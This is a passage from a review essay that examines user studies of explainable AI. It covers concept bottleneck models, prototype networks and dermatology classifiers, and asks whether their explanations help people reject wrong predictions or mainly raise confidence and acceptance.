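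With only two classes, a user who gets an item wrong when the model's label is wrong has given the same answer as the model, so the results can be converted into acceptance rates. Bogani and colleagues report some of the rates in the table. The others are calculated from the study's rounded averages and could be off by up to five points. The d′ values are illustrative.

| Task and support | Overall accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ |
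|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, label only | 81% | 88% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Emails, concepts shown | 83% | 87% | 32% | 1.6 |
| Sparrows, label only | 79% | 85% | 45% | 1.2 |
| Sparrows, concepts shown | 82% | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Sparrows, concepts users could change | 83% | 89% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Sparrows, only users who made changes | 86% | 91% | 35% | 1.7 |

The email result is the best evidence so far that a concept explanation can reduce overreliance. When the model mislabelled an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. The two groups accepted correct labels about equally often, so the concepts didn't simply make people reject more labels overall.

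The evidence is limited, though, because the corrected p-value is 0.047 and all the wrong labels came from a pool of six emails, so one or two unusual emails could have had a large influence. People who could change the concepts saw the same boxes, yet on these six emails they did not differ significantly from people who saw only the label. It would be odd if concepts helped people catch mistakes only when they couldn't change them. People with concepts also did not do detectably better on these emails than people who worked alone, so the concepts may have protected them from a misleading label without helping them notice anything they would have missed alone.

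Overall accuracy on emails was the same with both kinds of concept display, at 83 per cent, and this was not significantly better than the 81 per cent with the label alone. In ordinary use, following the model might be better still. It classified 92.3 per cent of its test emails correctly, and someone who accepted right and wrong labels at the rates in the table would get only about 85 per cent. (The researchers chose many of the emails for their difficulty, so people would probably do better on an ordinary inbox.)

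People without AI were right about sparrows 73 per cent of the time. Both concept displays improved on this significantly and the label alone did not, but neither concept display was significantly better than the label alone. A gain over the label appeared only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who could have changed the concepts but never did. The remaining users got 86 per cent right, compared with 79 per cent for the label alone (p = 0.049).

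Leaving these people out raised accuracy on wrongly labelled sparrows from 60 to 65 per cent and on correctly labelled ones from 89 to 91. Bogani and colleagues attribute the overall improvement mainly to better resistance to the model's errors. But eight of the ten labels were right, so the correctly labelled sparrows added 1.6 percentage points to overall accuracy and the wrongly labelled ones added only one. Compared with the label-only group, the users who intervened were significantly more accurate on sparrows that the model got right, while their advantage on those it got wrong could be due to chance. The evidence that they accepted more correct labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caught more mistakes.

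Without AI, people correctly identified about 69 per cent of the wrongly labelled sparrows, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in the three groups with AI. None of these differences was significant after correction, but all point towards overreliance.

### Who intervenes, and whether it helps

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). In the earlier experiments, five of the 12 clinicians and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players never changed them.

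People who intervened chose which concepts to change reasonably well. On sparrows, people changed 33 per cent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 per cent of the correct ones. On emails, they changed 22 and 9 per cent respectively. People do sometimes use a CBM as intended, but even those who intervened at least once changed only about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

Furby and colleagues counted an intervention (a click or slider movement) as a correction if the user changed a concept once and moved it close to 0 or 1. By that rule, about half of the clinicians' interventions and two-thirds of the Blackjack players' weren't corrections. Most of these were experiments to see how the model would react. Clinicians intervened less as the session went on. In Blackjack, the intervention rate fell for correct concepts but held steady for wrong ones, which suggests that players were still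 noticing errors.

Correcting a concept helps only if the label depends on it. The clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept list, but the model's diagnoses did not improve. Only 14 of their 93 interventions changed the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suspect that clinicians and the model give weight to different concepts. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar mismatch in *Selective Concept Models*. People choosing concepts for 900 bird images had individual preferences and struggled to identify the concepts that were most informative in theory. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) adds that people who intervene are sometimes mistaken or unsure.

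The same reason probably explains why interventions were associated with better answers on sparrows but not on emails. People got 88 per cent of sparrows right in trials where they intervened, compared with 79 per cent in other trials. On emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. Bogani and colleagues also tested the last stage of each model with the true concept values. The sparrow model then classified all 59 test photos correctly, up from 81.4 per cent with the concepts it had detected itself. The email model reached 93 per cent, up from 92.3. Correcting every sparrow concept could therefore fix every label, but correcting every email concept would barely improve accuracy, because most of the email model's mistakes didn't come from its concept detection.

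It is less clear that intervening caused the better answers on sparrows. People chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection can't fully explain the result, because leaving out the people who never clicked made no comparable difference on emails. But leaving them out did raise the odds of a right answer on emails, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people without AI, compared with a rise from 1.98 to 2.69 times on sparrows. Care may also help more when the task is to look closely at a bird's chest.

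The averages allow a more direct check on whether clicking helped. The whole group with clickable boxes got 83 per cent of sparrows right and the 56 people who clicked got 86, so the 30 who never clicked must have got about 77. They saw exactly what people with fixed boxes saw, but those people got 82 per cent. The 30 who never clicked were most likely less engaged. If Bogani and colleagues could have picked out the equivalent two-thirds of the group with fixed boxes, those people would have scored about 85 per cent without clicking on anything, so clicking itself would have added roughly one point. The calculation uses rounded averages and small differences, so it doesn't prove that interventions are useless, but it shows how much of the seven-point advantage over the label-only group could come from who chose to click.

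An experiment with a different kind of user control also showed no benefit. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which patches of a bird photo the CHM-Corr classifier should use, then see its new label and matches. CHM-Corr has no named concepts, but users can similarly test a label by changing what it is based on. The 18 participants, mostly machine-learning students, made 1,400 decisions. They judged 73.6 per cent of the original labels correctly when they could choose patches and 72.7 per cent with fixed explanations.

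When the original label was wrong, people rejected it 52.6 per cent of the time if it stayed the same after their changes, 62.1 per cent if it changed to another wrong label, and 65.4 per cent if it changed to the right one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people gain confidence in a label that stays the same. The photos on which the label didn't change may also have been harder for people to judge. Still, if the walker switches off a concept in a CBM and the label doesn't change, she could easily take this as support for the label, when the concept may simply have had little weight.

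### Confidence, trust and wrongly detected concepts

Bogani and colleagues asked people how sure they were of each answer and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence didn't differ between the four groups on emails. On sparrows, median confidence was 4 for people who could change the concepts and 3 for people without AI. The first group was also more accurate (83 per cent against 73), so its higher confidence may have been justified. Neither concept display raised confidence above that of the label-only group.

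Trust didn't rise either. After the task, people with AI support rated eight statements such as "I am confident in the system. I feel that it works well." The average scores did not differ significantly between the three groups in either experiment. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never clicked, the remaining users agreed less than the label-only group with one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user." Their median rating was 3.5 compared with 4 for emails, and 4 compared with 5 for sparrows.

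Only one statement out of eight stood out, which is weak evidence, but the same one stood out twice. People may have noticed the model's weaknesses by using the controls, or those who already doubted the model may have been more likely to use them. On this evidence, concept displays don't make people report more trust in a model. The result is less informative about whether their trust was warranted, because every participant saw a model that was right eight times out of ten.

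Wrong concepts could also make people reject a correct label. Bogani and colleagues looked for this among sparrows that the model had classified correctly. When people could only look at the concepts, each wrong one multiplied their odds of accepting the label by an estimated 0.72. Someone who would accept the label 90 per cent of the time when every concept was right would accept it 87 per cent of the time with one wrong concept and 82 per cent with two. When people could change the concepts, the estimate was slightly above 1, so wrong concepts did not make them less likely to accept the label.

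Neither estimate differs significantly from 1, but the two differ significantly from each other (p = 0.042) in an analysis that Bogani and colleagues call exploratory. They suggest that people who can fix a wrong concept may be less bothered by it. This is plausible and would be useful for designers to know, since a model can have poor concepts but good labels.

Some of the apparent errors may have come from the wording. The bird dataset has a colour concept called "brown crown", which Bogani and colleagues showed to participants as "crested head" and defined as a small tuft of feathers. A user who looked for a tuft could therefore find fault with a model that had judged the colour correctly. The email concepts were so open to interpretation that two of the researchers, labelling them independently, agreed only 74 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for sparrows. The team therefore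 analysed wrong concepts only for sparrows.

### Why the two papers point in different directions

Bogani and colleagues had at least 85 people in each group, while Furby and colleagues had 13 in each Blackjack group and 12 clinicians in total. In the Blackjack groups that saw only the recommended move, accuracy varied by about ten percentage points from player to player. Comparing two groups of this size would reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, but in the later study concepts improved on the label alone by just two to four points. Interventions produced no significant gain in Blackjack, but this is weak evidence that there was no gain.

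Bogani and colleagues also had better controls than the Blackjack study, with separate groups for people without AI and people with only a label. The closest the Blackjack study came to measuring people working alone was the first game, in which players chose 74.4 per cent of moves correctly, but they had less practice then than in later games. In the sparrow experiment from Bogani and colleagues' larger study, 196 people were excluded for failing an attention check, and 130 of them were in the group without AI. Since only the more attentive people remained in that group, its 73 per cent may be too high, and the benefit of the AI may be somewhat larger than measured.

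People's reasons for using the model differed between tasks. The clinicians had their own expertise, and Blackjack players may have had a favourite strategy that differed from the guide, so neither group had to rely on the model for an opinion. The sparrow participants were much more like the walker, since they had only just learned what the two species looked like. The controls also differed. Bogani and colleagues used simple on/off boxes and criticise the Blackjack sliders because a fact such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten has no sensible value halfway between true and false.

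The choice of measure probably matters most. Furby and colleagues inferred trust from agreement, while Bogani and colleagues separated the items that the model got right from those it got wrong. Based on the acceptance rates in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment, overall agreement with the model was about 77 per cent with the label alone, 82 per cent with fixed concepts and 80 per cent among people who changed the concepts. The model was right on 80 per cent of the photos, so by the reasoning that Furby and colleagues applied to their clinicians, fixed concepts led to slight overtrust and interventions made trust match the model's accuracy exactly. Yet the people who intervened still accepted about a third of the wrong labels.

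## Confidence that rises without accuracy

In several experiments, people who saw an explanation became more confident in their decisions, while the share of decisions they got right stayed about the same. In most of these experiments, the increase doesn't show that the explanation made people overconfident, because they may have been underconfident to begin with.

### What people are confident about

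The walker can be confident that her own answer is right, that the app's label is right, or that she understands why the app gave that label. If she accepts the label, it becomes her answer, so she should be equally confident in both. If she rejects it, more confidence in her own answer should mean less confidence in the label.

People can also feel that they understand an explanation that doesn't help them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people an AI's answers to abstract visual puzzles and to logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some people also saw reasons written by a language model. The reasons did not improve accuracy on the puzzles, but they raised it from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent on the logic questions. People rated their understanding almost as highly for the puzzles (4.1 out of 5), where the reasons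 didn't help, as for the logic questions (4.4), where they did.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations written by a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test with experts. In it, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, judged whether magnified photos of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation.

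The model works much like a concept bottleneck model. It checks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The explanation named the features, outlined where the model had found them, and showed whether the evidence for them was strong or weak.

The AI's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on nevi) from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. The table compares the second phase with the third. The confidence and trust scores are averages of the separate figures Chanda and colleagues give for certain and uncertain predictions.

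| Measure | AI diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 | < 0.0001 |

Chanda and colleagues report gains of 12.25 per cent in confidence and 17.52 per cent in trust, much larger than the rise of about 3.5 per cent in the average of each. They seem to have calculated the percentage change for each image and then averaged those changes, which exaggerates the rise. If a clinician's confidence goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average +25 per cent even though her average confidence is still 3.

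The p-values for confidence and trust are probably also too small, because the tests treated 1,714 ratings from 116 people as independent.

The explanations may not have caused the whole rise in confidence. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so they were diagnosing the same images for the third time when they saw the explanations. Practice alone could have made them more confident. Comparing them with a group that repeated the second phase without explanations would have shown how much of the rise came from practice.

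Reassurance from the wording about strong evidence can explain only a little of the rise in confidence. Confidence rose by 0.28 points on images where the model reported strong evidence and by 0.22 points on the others.

The agreement rates suggest that clinicians followed the model slightly more often with explanations but got no better at telling when it was wrong. The model was right on about 81 per cent of the test images. Based on that figure and the agreement rates, clinicians accepted roughly 80 per cent of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82 per cent with them. Their acceptance of wrong diagnoses rose from roughly 63 to 68 per cent, although this rise could be due to chance. Their ability to tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones (discrimination, or d′) was about 0.5 in both phases.

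Chanda and colleagues also expected clinicians to trust the model more when its reasons matched their own. Clinicians had marked their reasons in the first phase, so the researchers could measure the overlap with the model's reasons on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.27, about the same as between two clinicians (0.28).

When clinician and model agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between trust and overlap in their reasons was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for nevi. The model's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, and many clinicians disagreed with that reason. In the second phase, when clinicians couldn't see the model's reasons, the correlation was not significant. Shared reasons may therefore increase trust a little, at least for melanomas.

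### A later study that found a gain in accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 76 dermatologists, which also tracked their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the help of an AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013).

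The two studies are quite compatible, although this result seems to contradict the 2024 one. Judging by the p-values, the 2024 data fit a true change between a loss of about one percentage point and a gain of nearly three, and the 2025 data fit a gain of 0.6 to five points. Chance would produce a difference this large between the two gains roughly one time in five. The results for individual clinicians are even more alike. In each study, 45 per cent of the clinicians improved with explanations, while 29 per cent got worse in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2025.

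Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. In the 2025 study, dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence or trust. The classifier was better, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 per cent compared with 81 per cent in the earlier study. The display also showed only the explanation the model was most confident in, whereas they say the earlier display included weakly supported ones too. The last point is doubtful because, according to the 2024 methods section, clinicians saw a low-confidence feature only when the model had found no high-confidence one.

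The better classifier could have contributed to the gain, because agreeing with a model improves accuracy more when the model is more accurate. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement with the classifier rose from 85.5 to 87.4 per cent. Even if the dermatologists couldn't tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones at all, that rise would add about 1.4 points to their accuracy, half of the observed gain. Practice could account for some of the rest, since the explanations again came last.

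A difference between the samples is a less likely reason. Many of the clinicians credited as collaborators on the 2025 paper are also credited on the 2024 one, so a good number probably took part in both studies. Within the 2025 study, the gain was 3.2 points for the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam and 2.3 points for the 25 tested with a dedicated device. The smaller group's gain was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

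The 2025 study provides very little evidence about wrong predictions. The classifier was so accurate that each dermatologist would have seen only about two mistakes. Chanda and colleagues mention, in a passage on eye movements, that they found no significant difference between the phases when the model was wrong, but they don't report how often dermatologists accepted its mistakes. Dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the model (22.7 on average with explanations, compared with 16.7 when they agreed). Accepting a mistake means agreeing with the model, so dermatologists probably scrutinize the mistakes they accept less than the ones they reject.

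Because the researchers didn't ask about confidence, nobody knows whether it rose along with accuracy this time, or by how much.

### Prototypes, puzzles and the effect of repetition

A smaller study found a similar pattern with prototype explanations. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Ten clinicians, mostly sonographers, estimated the age in 65 images by eye, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate plus matched image parts and heatmaps.

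The model's estimate cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations brought it to 14.3, but that change could easily be due to chance, since six clinicians improved and four got worse. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (p = 0.014), but their trust in the model did not. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, though that could also be due to chance.

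The 0.06-point rise in confidence is tiny, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have felt surer only because they were doing the task for the third time. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more confidence ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3, so they became surer of some estimates and less sure of others. They also tended to be the ones whose accuracy improved. We would expect this pattern if they were using the explanations to adjust their confidence, but it is almost invisible in the average rating.

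Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives better evidence that repetition is not the only cause. In it, 27 people answered each visual puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer and their confidence at each step. Across the three steps, accuracy went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 per cent, and confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81. A second look with the AI's answer did not raise confidence, but a third look with an explanation did (p = 0.010). The explanation's effect did not depend measurably on whether the AI was right.

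It isn't clear how common this pattern is. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that explainable AI raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured its effect on decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change in accuracy. By this count, a rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is the exception. But some of the improvements may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. One example in the review, a rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent in neurosurgical diagnosis, appears to measure the effect of AI assistance as a whole.

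### Whether more confidence means worse calibration

An experimenter who knows only that explanations raised confidence and not accuracy can't tell whether they corrected underconfidence or caused overconfidence. Suppose a dermatologist using an AI gets 75 of 100 diagnoses right both with and without explanations, but the explanations raise her average confidence by ten points. If her confidence rose from 65 to 75 per cent, she was underconfident before and is now well calibrated. If it rose from 75 to 85 per cent, she was well calibrated before and is now overconfident.

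The experimenter could answer that question from her average confidence in per cent, but would have to look at her confidence separately for right and wrong decisions to tell whether the explanations helped her recognise her mistakes.

| Case | Average confidence | On 75 right decisions | On 25 wrong decisions | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, no explanations | 65% | 67% | 59% | −10 points |
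| Then surer only when right | 75% | 81% | 57% | 0 |
| Or surer of everything | 75% | 77% | 69% | 0 |
| Well calibrated, no explanations | 75% | 77% | 69% | 0 |
| Then surer of everything | 85% | 87% | 79% | +10 points |

If she starts out underconfident, her average confidence can rise to match her accuracy in two ways, with very different results for her patients. She may become surer only of her right decisions, which widens the gap in confidence between her right and wrong decisions from eight points to 24 and makes low confidence a useful signal to ask a colleague. Or she may become surer of all her decisions, which leaves the gap at eight points and makes her ten points surer of each mistake.

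The 2024 melanoma data can't settle either question as published, because Chanda and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 and it is unclear how to convert the ratings into percentages. If 1 means 0 per cent and 10 means 100, clinicians' average confidence rose from about 72 to 75 per cent, which made them almost perfectly calibrated before the explanations and two points overconfident afterwards. But someone guessing between two diagnoses has a 50 per cent chance of being right, so perhaps 1 should mean 50 per cent. Average confidence would then have risen from about 86 to 88 per cent, and the clinicians would have been about 14 points overconfident both before and after. With either conversion, the explanations added no more than about two points of overconfidence.

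The researchers have published the clinicians' individual answers, so someone could still compare confidence in right and wrong diagnoses. That comparison would be more informative than another study reporting only averages.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports nearly this kind of data. Without explanations, people's average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.86 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.70 when it was wrong. With an explanation of the AI's verdict, the averages were 5.81 and 5.59, and with an explanation of its uncertainty they were 5.80 and 5.76. Explanations had no significant effect on overall confidence, much as Bogani and colleagues found for concepts compared with labels alone. But because these figures are split by whether the AI was right, they don't show how confident people were when they themselves were right or wrong.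 For example, someone who confidently and correctly rejects bad advice raises the average for wrong advice, although her confidence is justified.

### Confidence in a wrong diagnosis

Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Improving trust and confidence in medical skin lesion diagnosis*, showed 156 survey participants ten skin images with a classifier's diagnosis and asked them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Participants then rated their confidence again when shown artificial images that the classifier gave the same diagnosis and others that it gave a different one. The sixth diagnosis was deliberately wrong. The figures for the nine correct diagnoses are averages calculated from the results for each image.

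| Group | Correct diagnoses, before | Correct diagnoses, after | Wrong diagnosis, before | Wrong diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 73 | 81 | 39 | 62 |
| Non-experts | 69 | 77 | 54 | 76 |

Confidence rose by about eight points on the correct diagnoses and by about 22 on the wrong one. Before rating the example images, experts were 34 points less confident in the wrong diagnosis than in the correct ones, but afterwards the gap was only 19 points. For non-experts, it shrank from 15 points to one. If this held in general, it would be much more serious than a small rise in average confidence, because the examples would be removing people's doubts where they were most justified.

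However, this is only one image, and people were least confident in its diagnosis to begin with, so their confidence had the most room to rise. No group rated the diagnoses twice without the examples. Explanations had also somewhat influenced the "before" ratings, because participants used one to classify each image themselves before they saw the classifier's diagnosis.

### Neighbours that lowered confidence

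Showing people similar images doesn't always make them more confident. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as being about baseball. Participants could easily see whether it was, so the hard part was predicting when the classifier would be wrong. They made 60 predictions in three blocks of 20 and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the last two blocks, one of the two conditions also included the four pictures closest to the one being judged, according to the classifier's features.

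In the final block, people who saw these neighbours predicted the classifier's answer correctly 14.3 times out of 20, compared with 12.8 times for the others. They were less confident over the last two blocks, at 4.75 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.89 for the others. Among people who reported the same confidence, those who saw the neighbours were more accurate.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The classifier was right on 14 pictures in each block, so anyone who predicted every time that it would be right would have scored 14. The difference in confidence is small, and Glasgow and colleagues don't report whether the groups already differed in the first block, before anyone saw neighbours. In both groups, confidence was about equally useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. Lower confidence was an improvement only if people had been overconfident, which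 these ratings can't show.

Still, the result shows that seeing more similar images does not always make people more confident. The researchers chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so a football match might appear among baseball games. Such a mixture shows that the classifier could have chosen either class, whereas the walker sees only five photos of the predicted species and can't tell whether there was any such conflict.

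The neighbours also made people's own judgements of the pictures less accurate. People correctly recognised whether a picture was about baseball 98 per cent of the time without neighbours and about 93 per cent of the time with them. On one picture, only 56 per cent of people who saw neighbours were correct, compared with 99 per cent of those who saw the picture alone.

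## Why explanations of wrong predictions convince people

People can accept a wrong label because its explanation looks about as good as a correct label's, or because they are so ready to accept labels that even a poor explanation convinces them. Similar-looking explanations lower discrimination (d′), while readiness to accept pushes the acceptance bias (c) below zero. Researchers have proposed several causes of each kind. User studies so far weren't designed to separate these causes, so most of the evidence comes from tests of models rather than people.

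### The app shows only the winner's evidence

ProtoPNet picks the species with the highest class score and then displays the patches that produced that score. Suppose the walker photographs a Brewer's sparrow, and the app computes these scores (invented for illustration).

| Species | Head similarity | Wing similarity | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow (predicted) | 2.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
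| Brewer's sparrow (correct) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

If these were the only two species, the softmax function would give the clay-coloured sparrow a probability of only 55 per cent. The walker's screen shows a head that scores 2.9 and a wing that scores 2.6, both from clay-coloured sparrows. It doesn't show the Brewer's sparrow's head, which scores 3.2 and is the best match for any part of her bird.

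Whatever the numbers, the model predicts a wrong species only if it scores at least as high as the correct one. So the evidence she sees for a wrong label is always at least as strong, by the model's measure, as the evidence for the correct species would have been. That evidence is weak only when the correct species also matched poorly, perhaps because the photo is blurred.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues argue that people accept wrong labels at a high rate because the display shows examples only from the top-ranked species, and these often look deceptively like the photo. They also found that the omitted species carry useful information.

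They trained a second network to judge whether two photos show the same species, and had it compare each new bird with one training photo from each of the classifier's ten highest-ranked species. Re-ranking the ten by these comparisons alone raised accuracy from 85.8 to 87.7 per cent for a good classifier and from 63.0 to 71.6 per cent for a weaker one. So the photos of runners-up could expose some mistakes, at least to a network trained to compare birds. (With dog breeds, the same procedure lowered accuracy, from 85.8 to 83.4 per cent for the best classifier.)

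I expect selection to matter most where the classes look alike. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen show a nearest-neighbour classifier that labelled an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute because its training photos of parachutes had the same clouds and blue sky. Those photos were the best evidence available for "parachute", but they would convince hardly anyone that the ibex was one.

Selection also can't be the full explanation, because people accept wrong labels even when the display contains no matching evidence. GradCAM heatmaps show no training photos, yet HIVE's participants accepted most of the wrong bird labels shown with them. ProtoTree doesn't add up the evidence for each species and pick the highest total, yet its users could barely tell right labels from wrong ones.

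### The model and the viewer see different similarities

When the walker compares two patches, she assumes that the model matched them for roughly the same reasons they look alike to her. Chen and colleagues offered some support for this. They searched the whole dataset for the patches closest to a prototype and found that these generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. But the walker sees the closest patch in a single photo, which may be much further from the prototype than the closest patches among thousands of photos.

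Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the assumption in both directions. They first looked for patches that ProtoPNet rates as similar but people do not. They took a correctly classified bird photo in which the network had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head, and added noise too faint for a person to notice, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. They chose the noise so that the network would match the prototype somewhere else. In one example, it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than before.

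They tried this on 200 photos, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted an attempt as successful if they could move at least one of the five. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of photos with one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0 per cent with another. Training the networks on noisy images cut these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also cut accuracy on ordinary photos by about 20 percentage points.

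This shows that two image parts can get a high similarity score without looking alike, but it doesn't explain overreliance very well, because nobody adds such noise to the walker's photos. If someone did, she would see a head paired with a stomach and probably reject the label, even though the label was correct in these tests.

In another, more worrying experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a common file format that leaves faint traces in an image. The networks then classified 80 to 82 per cent of test photos correctly when photos of the same species were compressed, but only 45 to 50 per cent when none were. Similarity scores also fell sharply for photos that looked the same to a person. The networks had learned to use the compression traces, but the explanations didn't show this.

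Something like this could easily happen by accident. If most of the app's photos of clay-coloured sparrows came from a website that compresses its images, a compressed photo of a Brewer's sparrow might match them partly because of the compression. The app would put boxes around two sparrow heads, and the walker would correctly agree that they look alike, but that resemblance wouldn't be why the app chose the label.

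Designers can reduce this particular problem by compressing training photos at random. When Hoffmann and colleagues did this, the similarity scores still shifted somewhat, and accuracy was 75 to 77 per cent, compared with 76 to 78 per cent without compression. They describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They didn't test users.

Davoodi and colleagues asked people to judge the output of six part-prototype models and a seventh method that extracts recurring image parts. They trained the methods on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. In some tasks, Mechanical Turk workers saw two highlighted patches and chose which one showed a relevant part of the subject. In others, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it had matched, and chose the pair in which the prototype and region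 showed the same thing. Workers could also answer "both" or "neither" in every task.

| Method | Prototypes people found acceptable | Matched pairs people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet (the best on both tests) | 95.2% | 43.0% |

A prototype can therefore be clear while its match looks wrong. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction, so these matches were not minor ones.

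They also give a reason for the mismatch. A classifier can be correct as long as the photo is closer to the right class than to the others, even if it isn't close to any of them. When they trained TesNet on the seven kinds of animal with one prototype for each, it reached about 88 per cent accuracy, although the prototypes resembled the regions they matched very little.

People may accept a wrong label even if most of the pairs look dissimilar to them. In HIVE, they saw ten pairs for each ProtoPNet prediction, and two or three good ones may have been enough to persuade them. The mismatch between what people and models treat as similar is a better explanation for people's difficulty telling right predictions from wrong ones than for overreliance. The near-zero correlation in HIVE between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings supports this. If the resemblance people see has little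 to do with why the model chose a label, looking for it won't tell them much about whether the label is right. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare the pairs for right and wrong predictions, but Davoodi and colleagues report only one figure for both.

### The listed concepts may not drive the label

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes the label from named concepts alone, which should make it safer in this respect. But each concept reaches the last stage of the model as a number, which can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Researchers call this information leakage.

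Clay-coloured and Brewer's sparrows both have brown backs. Suppose the app's CBM has learned to return about 0.97 for "brown back" when it sees a clay-coloured sparrow and about 0.88 when it sees a Brewer's sparrow, and to label the bird clay-coloured above 0.92 and Brewer's below it. The app displays "brown back: present" in both cases. If a Brewer's sparrow gets 0.95, the app labels it clay-coloured, but the walker finds no concept to correct because the bird does have a brown back. Displaying the number wouldn't help, because she would read 0.95 as the app being 95 per cent sure that the back is brown. If the app had correctly labelled a Brewer's sparrow and she intervened to confirm its brown back by setting the value to 1, the label would wrongly change to clay-coloured.

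Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). They trained CBMs to grade knee x-rays using only one of the ten clinical signs at a time, and compared them with a model that received the true value of that sign. A CBM that had no information beyond that sign should do no better than the comparison model.

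| Model | Typical error with one sign | Typical error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values of the signs | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| CBM with both stages trained together | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CBM with the stages trained separately | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |

When both stages were trained together, the CBM predicted the grade much more accurately from one sign than that sign's true value would allow, and nearly as accurately as from all ten. The number labelled "bone spurs", for example, must have carried information about the grade that had nothing to do with bone spurs. Training the stages separately removed the effect, because the last stage then learned from the signs' true values, without the extra information.

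Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the parts of a photo that influenced each concept. The concept "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg, even when they trained the stages separately. This evidence is weaker because they suspect existing heatmap methods may not suit CBMs.

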